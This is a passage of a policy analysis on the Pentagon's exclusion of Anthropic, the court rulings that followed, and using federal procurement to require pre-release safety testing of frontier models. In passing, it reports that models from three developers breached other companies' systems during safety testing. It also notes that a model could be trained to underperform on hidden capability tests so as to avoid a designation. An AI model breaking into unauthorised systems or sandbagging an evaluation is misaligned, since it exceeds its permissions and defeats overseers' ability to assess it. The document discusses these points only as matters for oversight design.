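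Anthropic answered that it had no "kill switch". According to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the majority replied that the department would need new versions and could not use AI systems "trapped in amber". *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority noted Claude's restrictions had already blocked government users more than once. The majority also gave the secretary wide latitude on national security. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down during important operations.

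On free speech, the majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy. But it found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from many of the same events. The courts may have differed partly because Lin's case included Trump's and Hegseth's posts, which attacked a "woke" company and its "arrogance", while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 act.

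The courts also disagreed about notice. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it did not receive the written determination behind its exclusion until 19 March, 16 days after Hegseth signed it. The majority held that urgency justified the delay, and that any error was harmless because Anthropic later replied and Hegseth rejected its arguments in June. Lin saw no urgency and thought an earlier reply could have corrected the department's mistake about how Claude works.

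### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had taken "manipulate" out of context. The word follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she read it as covering only deliberate subversion by deceptive means. On her reading, it does not cover a supplier that openly enforces the terms of its own contract.

Both readings have some support in the text. Congress wrote "any person" in the 2018 act where the 2010 law has "an adversary", and "extract data" does not necessarily imply malice. Both points favour the majority. But the majority defines "manipulate" so broadly that it is hard to see why Congress listed sabotage separately.

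Ordinary safety training could also meet the majority's definition. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, such as help with making a nerve agent, and a developer that does this "controls" the model and "denies" a function. The secretary must still find a significant risk and consider less intrusive measures before excluding a developer. The department is unlikely to exclude every developer, but the secretary would largely decide which ones to exclude.

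Henderson warned that any company replacing Anthropic would face the same choice: accept the secretary's demands or risk "being designated a national security threat".

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 definition, so the two decisions are compatible as interpretations of different statutes. Their accounts of why the department acted are harder to reconcile.

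On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided the petition by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant it. Morse relied on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive. The exclusion remains in force in the meantime.

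### What happened to Anthropic's business

The dispute immediately hurt Anthropic's business outside the military as well. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that if all the measures took effect, it would lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers linked to the department. It estimated the total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". The government did not rebut these figures, but they are Anthropic's own forecasts, made as a party to the lawsuit.

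Revenue instead rose to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. This does not prove the forecast wrong, because Lin's order of 26 March had blocked the broadest measures. She gave little weight to the company's growth after that date for the same reason. The exclusion under the 2018 act stayed in force throughout, and Anthropic could evidently withstand it, but the company's growth does not show whether it could have withstood Hegseth's full ban. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the D.C. Circuit described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" when it refused to pause the exclusion.

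After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

### What rival developers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. OpenAI said that the department could use its models for all lawful purposes, and that the agreement contained limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Those limits relied heavily on existing law and department policy.

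OpenAI also described technical safeguards. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just gained from his company's loss, which is a reason to discount his view somewhat. A technical safeguard can in principle stop a prohibited use, which Anthropic's contractual bans could not. But if OpenAI's written limits go no further than the law, they give little protection against lawful uses that the developer considers dangerous.

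The two companies' positions were closer than the public quarrel suggested. Both objected to mass surveillance and to autonomous weapons without proper human control. They differed mainly on whether a supplier could forbid lawful uses. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

### NSPM-11 and later contracts

President Trump issued NSPM-11 in June 2026, while both lawsuits were pending. The memorandum lets defence and intelligence agencies end contracts over a pattern of conduct at odds with its AI policies, without calling the supplier a security risk.

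Canceling a contract is much easier to defend in court than what the department did to Anthropic. Federal contracts usually let an agency cancel for its own convenience, and Lin's ruling left the department free to end its contracts lawfully. A supplier could still sue for retaliation.

The memorandum leaves much to officials' judgement, since "a pattern of conduct" might mean repeated breaches or repeated refusals to accept new terms. A developer can't easily tell how many restrictions it can propose without risking its existing contracts.

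### Using the same power to require safety

A different secretary could equally use this power to demand more restrictions, by refusing to buy any model without a ban on autonomous killing or by requiring tests that the developer would rather skip. The deference that the D.C. Circuit showed Hegseth would help that secretary too. Supporters of safety conditions who want agencies to have wide discretion over AI suppliers therefore have to accept that a later administration may use that discretion to remove safeguards.

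Anthropic's refusal fits the earlier estimate that a developer with large private sales can turn down a burdensome condition. But Anthropic is unusual. It said that giving up the two bans "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Few developers would feel that strongly about a testing requirement, which would mainly take time and money.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during ordinary bargaining over GenAI.mil, before Hegseth made any threat, but kept the last two under far heavier pressure. Conditions may work well on terms that a developer considers negotiable and badly on the few it does not, though one negotiation is weak evidence for a general rule.

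The effect on other developers is harder to observe. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people working in AI warned that the government's actions would discourage open debate about the technology's risks. A developer that wants military work may now leave a restriction out of its first draft, and nobody outside the company would know it had considered one.

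## Pre-release testing and proposals to make it a condition of sale

The US government already tests frontier models before release, but only when developers agree. It could use its purchasing to make that testing compulsory, either gradually through contract terms or openly through a published condition.

### The Commerce Department's agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is an office within NIST, the federal standards agency. In August 2024 its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to evaluate their models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

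By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models, according to Tillipman. That is about two a month since the first agreements. Developers will therefore hand over models without a legal duty to do so, but the count doesn't indicate how rigorous the tests were or whether any developer changed a model because of the results.

In March 2026, CAISI agreed to support evaluations for USAi, the GSA platform that federal agencies use to try out and adopt AI.

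### The June 2026 order

An early draft of the president's order would have made vetting before release mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order that President Trump signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, is voluntary. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up this process:

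1. Officials build a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Department of War, decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as utilities can strengthen their defences early.

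Under a disclaimer, nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licences for developing or releasing a model. Another provision prevents the order from giving anyone enforceable rights.

The 30 days end when trusted partners receive the model. If a developer gave it to partners two weeks before public release, the government could have it 44 days before public release.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a nerve agent but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. Three weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation had asked the president to include chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks.

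### What the government has done since June

About a week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. CAISI continued testing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight within the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see.

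Officials finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Three days later they went through it with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House planned to show it only to participants. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found it still unpublished on 10 September. By then federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the secrecy, according to Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026).

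Outsiders therefore can't tell how many models have gone through the framework or whether it has changed any release. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* predicted that the framework would mirror evaluations already under way. If it does, the framework changed little for the five companies that had agreements with CAISI.

In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. They promised internal controls, outside audits and review by an independent board committee. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" but that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

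Trump then created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In October it told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). In December it agreed deadlines with the companies, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form a safety monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards in place. The promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

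### Tillipman's three routes to a mandate

Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argued three weeks after the June order that its disclaimer would not keep the testing voluntary for long. She described three routes by which purchasing could make it compulsory:

- **Statute.** Congress could tell agencies to buy only from developers that take part, much as Section 508 tells them to buy accessible technology.
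- **Executive policy.** The president or OMB could set the requirement, and agencies could turn it into contract clauses, as they did with the "Unbiased AI Principles".
- **Individual contracts.** An official could give a better score to bidders that took part, or count participation as evidence that a firm is responsible enough to hold the contract. A main contractor could demand the same of its suppliers.

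She thinks agencies will want to do this because few can judge a model's hacking ability themselves, and no official wants to have chosen the model that later causes a major cyber incident. Officials can cite a central government evaluation to defend their choice.

The legal part of this argument is strong. The disclaimer rules out requiring a licence to release a model, but a condition of sale would not be such a requirement, because a developer that refused testing could still release its model and sell it to everyone except the government. A later executive order could also change the policy, within the limits on presidential contracting power described earlier.

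Tillipman's prediction about what agencies will do is less certain. GSA finished its main AI clause more than three months after the order, and published accounts of the clause describe no duty to take part in testing. The administration also chose voluntary promises again in September and December. Tillipman gives two precedents for a voluntary scheme becoming a requirement, FedRAMP and CMMC. FedRAMP fits well, but the Pentagon suspended outside certification under CMMC 20 days after her article appeared.

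Agencies could require testing in individual contracts without a decision by the White House, so they could already be doing it. Outsiders would have to search thousands of separate solicitations to find out. TechTarget also warned that participation might become an unofficial requirement for businesses with federal contracts.

Developers' support for the order is only weak evidence that pressure from government buyers works. OpenAI said within days that it would comply, and Anthropic praised the order. But both had let the government test their models since 2024, and Tillipman herself notes that developers' best argument against a compulsory system is that they accept a voluntary one.

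Taking part could also cost developers very little, because officials can examine a model while the company is still testing it. Developers would risk losing a meaningful amount of private sales only if the release were delayed.

Even if participation were compulsory, it would not be a safety requirement, because the order contains no test that a model must pass and no duty to fix what officials find. To make models safer, a condition would have to specify what the developer must do after the test. A "covered" model has unusually strong cyber capabilities, and the order directs officials to help agencies and operators of critical infrastructure get access to such models where appropriate. An agency that wanted a model to find flaws in its own software might therefore prefer one with the "covered" label.

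### A standard that bidders cannot see

Suppose an agency awards ten points out of 100 for joining the framework, and a small developer that nobody invited to the August briefing loses the contract by four points. The developer can protest that the criterion was unreasonable or that the agency scored its bid wrongly. But it could not have read the framework before deciding whether to join, and it has no right to see how a model performed on the benchmark, because officials share assessments only "as appropriate".

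The NSA director can also designate a model whose developer never asked for a decision. The order does not guarantee developers any of the notice and hearing rights that Title VI gives grant recipients.

Smaller developers worry about who benefits. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reported that critics are concerned the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the public would not learn the criteria, which companies are covered or who the trusted partners are.

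Keeping some of this secret is justified because a developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to do badly on them and so avoid the label. Tillipman accepts confidential tests but thinks the general standard should be public and that there should be a way to challenge a result. She would have CAISI publish the methods, let accredited outside assessors do much of the testing, and confine the NSA's classified information to an annex.

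The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and apply it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from developers. But the centres it names work under contracts with the Department of War, so their independence would be in doubt when assessing a company that the department was fighting in court.

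The same conflict affects the NSA. In its May letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that reviewers step aside when their agency is in litigation or a contract dispute with the developer. Under that rule, NSA staff would probably have had to stay out of decisions about Anthropic's models for most of 2026.

### Proposals for an open condition

The letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation has the most direct proposal for a safety condition on federal contracts. The condition would cover developers that spent at least $100 million on computing to train frontier models in the past year, or that earn at least $500 million a year from AI. It would count affiliated companies together, so a developer could not avoid the rule by splitting up.

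CAISI and its parent agency would write the test methods. Unlike the June order, the letter implies that a model can fail, because a developer would need a "greenlight" before winning federal contracts, but it does not define a passing result. The group also asked the president to use the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers, a requirement that would apply whether or not they sold to the government.

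By August, Americans for Responsible Innovation was putting more weight on binding law. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) calls for a federal regulator with safety standards that could never fall below a level already set. The government could intervene against an imminent threat that the standards had missed, subject to prompt court review.

Bills in Congress have mostly taken the same direct approach. A June draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override some state laws, according to Pillsbury (2026). Trahan wants the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them and submit to outside audits, as quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*.

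The annual defence act that Congress passed in December 2025 comes closer to a funding condition. It required the Pentagon to write security standards for the AI it buys, covering risks such as theft and tampering, and to build on existing schemes such as CMMC. Because outside certification has been suspended, it is unclear who would check suppliers against those standards.

### California's use of state purchasing

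Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-5-26 on 30 March 2026. The order calls public procurement "one of the most powerful tools available to governments to shape market behavior", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up*. It gave two state departments 120 days, until 28 July, to recommend new certifications for AI vendors.

Under a proposal in a California executive order, AI vendors would attest to their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. *California to bar AI vendors that can’t prove bias safeguards* (2026) presented this as a bar on vendors without those safeguards. But Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) called the order "legally modest" because it only asked for recommendations that the state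 may later put into contracts.

According to Akin's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), the order would apply to vendors anywhere in the country that want to sell to California agencies, but it does not affect existing contracts. The order also directs state officials to review federal procurement designations, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* (2026). California could therefore decide for itself whether to buy from a company the federal government had excluded.

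The listed certifications do not mention testing for dangerous capabilities, and a vendor's own statement is the weakest form of checking. The state could add such tests later, but its law on frontier models already gives it a more direct way to require them.

### A worked design for three duties

If GSA wanted one published condition covering testing, model weights and incidents, it could negotiate a single agreement with each large developer. Agencies and resellers could then supply only models from developers that had signed. The size thresholds in the May letter would exempt a start-up that builds a product on someone else's model.

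| | Dangerous-capability testing | Protection of model weights | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause | Run named tests before anyone outside the company can use the model | Meet named security controls wherever the weights are stored | Report listed events within 72 hours |
| Checker | CAISI and accredited assessors | Government security staff | The contracting agency |
| Evidence | Full results, test logs and a digital fingerprint of the model | Inspections and simulated break-ins | Reports, compared with state filings and employees' accounts |
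| Sanction | No federal sales of that model | Part of payment withheld, then no new orders | Termination for concealment; no penalty for prompt reporting |
| Reach | Every base model the developer wants to sell to the government, including inside other products | The same base models, at every site | The whole company, including unreleased models |

Existing state laws would supply much of the text for a federal clause. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the California, New York and Illinois laws share a core duty to publish and implement a safety framework. In California, the framework must explain how a large developer judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it will do about that danger, and how it protects unreleased weights. The federal clause could require a developer to follow its own framework for every model it sells to the government.

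This would add little paperwork, and it would apply the False Claims Act to promises the company had already made. But developers choose what to promise in their frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years. GSA could attach the current framework to the contract and accept only changes that made it stricter. GSA would also need to set some minimum terms of its own.

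A testing clause could read, "Before any external release, the developer shall complete the tests in Schedule A and deliver the full results to CAISI." Schedule A would name the dangers to test for, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and set a minimum amount of testing. For example, it might require specialists to spend 200 hours testing a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse requests. Without such requirements, a developer could satisfy the clause by recording a few refusals.

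CAISI would repeat a sample of the tests, and the fingerprint would show that the developer released the same model it had tested. If the results crossed a danger threshold in the developer's framework, the developer could not sell the model to agencies until it had added the safeguards it promised in that framework. CAISI could update Schedule A every six months without reopening the contract.

The security duty would explicitly cover the developer's own model weights, which existing defence clauses generally leave out. It could start from CMMC Level 3 and add AI-specific controls, such as limits on how much data can leave a training cluster at once and a requirement that two people approve any copying of the weights.

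Government staff could do the checking because there are few companies. If five inspectors spent six weeks a year at each of a dozen developers, the work would take 360 person-weeks, or about eight full-time staff.

Cost is the main difficulty. At the lower profit estimate used earlier, a developer could justify spending about $82 million a year on compliance to avoid losing federal sales. The hypothetical testing programme costs $50 million, which leaves $32 million for security and reporting. Defending against a foreign intelligence service could easily cost more than that. A developer that already planned to spend the money would lose nothing by agreeing, but the government might have to pay part of the cost for others.

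The incident clause would list the events to report: theft of weights or unauthorised access to them, a model breaking into a system it had no permission to enter, and a safeguard failure that gave someone serious help with a weapon. It would apply both before and after release. Nolan reported that in August 2026 Meta became the third major developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that a model had breached another company's systems during safety testing. A clause limited to products in government use could have missed all three incidents.

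State definitions would not be enough here. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the theft of model weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline that a federal clause could copy.

The agency couldn't inspect incidents it didn't know about, so it would depend on employees to report any that their company hid. Penalties for the incidents themselves would encourage companies to hide them. A developer that reported a stolen model within a day would therefore not be penalized for discovering a flaw late, though it would still have to fix its security.

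The December promises could help with all three duties. A contracting officer could ask each developer to name its auditor, set a date for the audit report and give the government a copy. That would let the government enforce a promise that is now voluntary.

### Fewer suppliers and separate versions

Some developers would refuse to sign, leaving agencies with less choice. If three of five suppliers left, the remaining two could charge more, and officials would be reluctant to punish either. Publishing the tests would reduce the risk of refusals, because developers could work out what compliance would cost before deciding. An agency with an urgent need could use a waiver, but if waivers were frequent, developers would learn that they could ignore the condition. GSA could publish each waiver and let it expire after six months.

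A developer could also try to avoid testing its newest model by selling agencies an older one. Under the testing clause, a developer that released a model to private customers without testing it could not sell that model to the government later, so it would have to decide before release whether it wanted the federal business. With federal sales below 1% of revenue, some developers might give up those sales for a model they were in a hurry to launch, and the condition would then miss some of the models that most need testing.

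Separately configured government versions are less of a problem. If they share a base model with the commercial product, the tests and weight protections cover both.

### Capture and political misuse

Frontier developers know the most about their own models, so any agency that writes tests will rely on them. The developers may steer the agency towards tests that they already pass or that smaller rivals can't afford. Tillipman expects the companies already involved to help write the voluntary framework's terms. The design above would separate the people who write the tests from those who run them, but the agency would still depend on industry expertise. Auditors whom the developer chooses and pays also have a reason to be lenient, so GSA could assign the auditor and charge the developer a fixed fee.

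The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, fears that the condition would change over time. A government might first ask for guardrails against cyber weapons and later ask a developer to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. The fear is reasonable because federal contracts already contain rules on political neutrality, and the Department of War used its buying power against two of Anthropic's safeguards.

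A closed list of tests would help because officials could not reject a model for any other reason. GSA could also copy the Title VI procedure and give a developer written notice, time to correct the problem, a hearing and a finding on the record before excluding it. In an emergency, GSA could suspend purchases immediately, provided the developer could get a quick review.

These protections would bind only officials who acted under the clause. The Secretary of War could still use the separate supply chain power that the D.C. Circuit upheld in September, and a new president could order GSA to rewrite the list.

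### Would direct legislation work better?

A law could cover every frontier developer, including those that sell nothing to the government, and impose fines based on the harm rather than the size of a contract. It would also be harder for a new president to reverse. For these reasons, a well-written law would be better than the design above.

According to Duball, the president opposed federal legislation as of late September and Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said advances in technology had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. A purchasing condition could start sooner than legislation and give CAISI experience with test methods that a later law could adopt.

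It could also weaken support for that law, as the NIH Guidelines may have weakened support for a law on recombinant DNA. GSA could reduce this risk by publishing which developers have not signed.

A federal statute could also weaken a contract clause that borrowed from state law. If Congress overrode the state rules for several years, as the Obernolte and Trahan draft might, developers could stop updating the frameworks they had written to comply. If a contract included the framework as one of its own terms, the framework would still bind the developer until the contract expired, unless the federal law overrode that term too.
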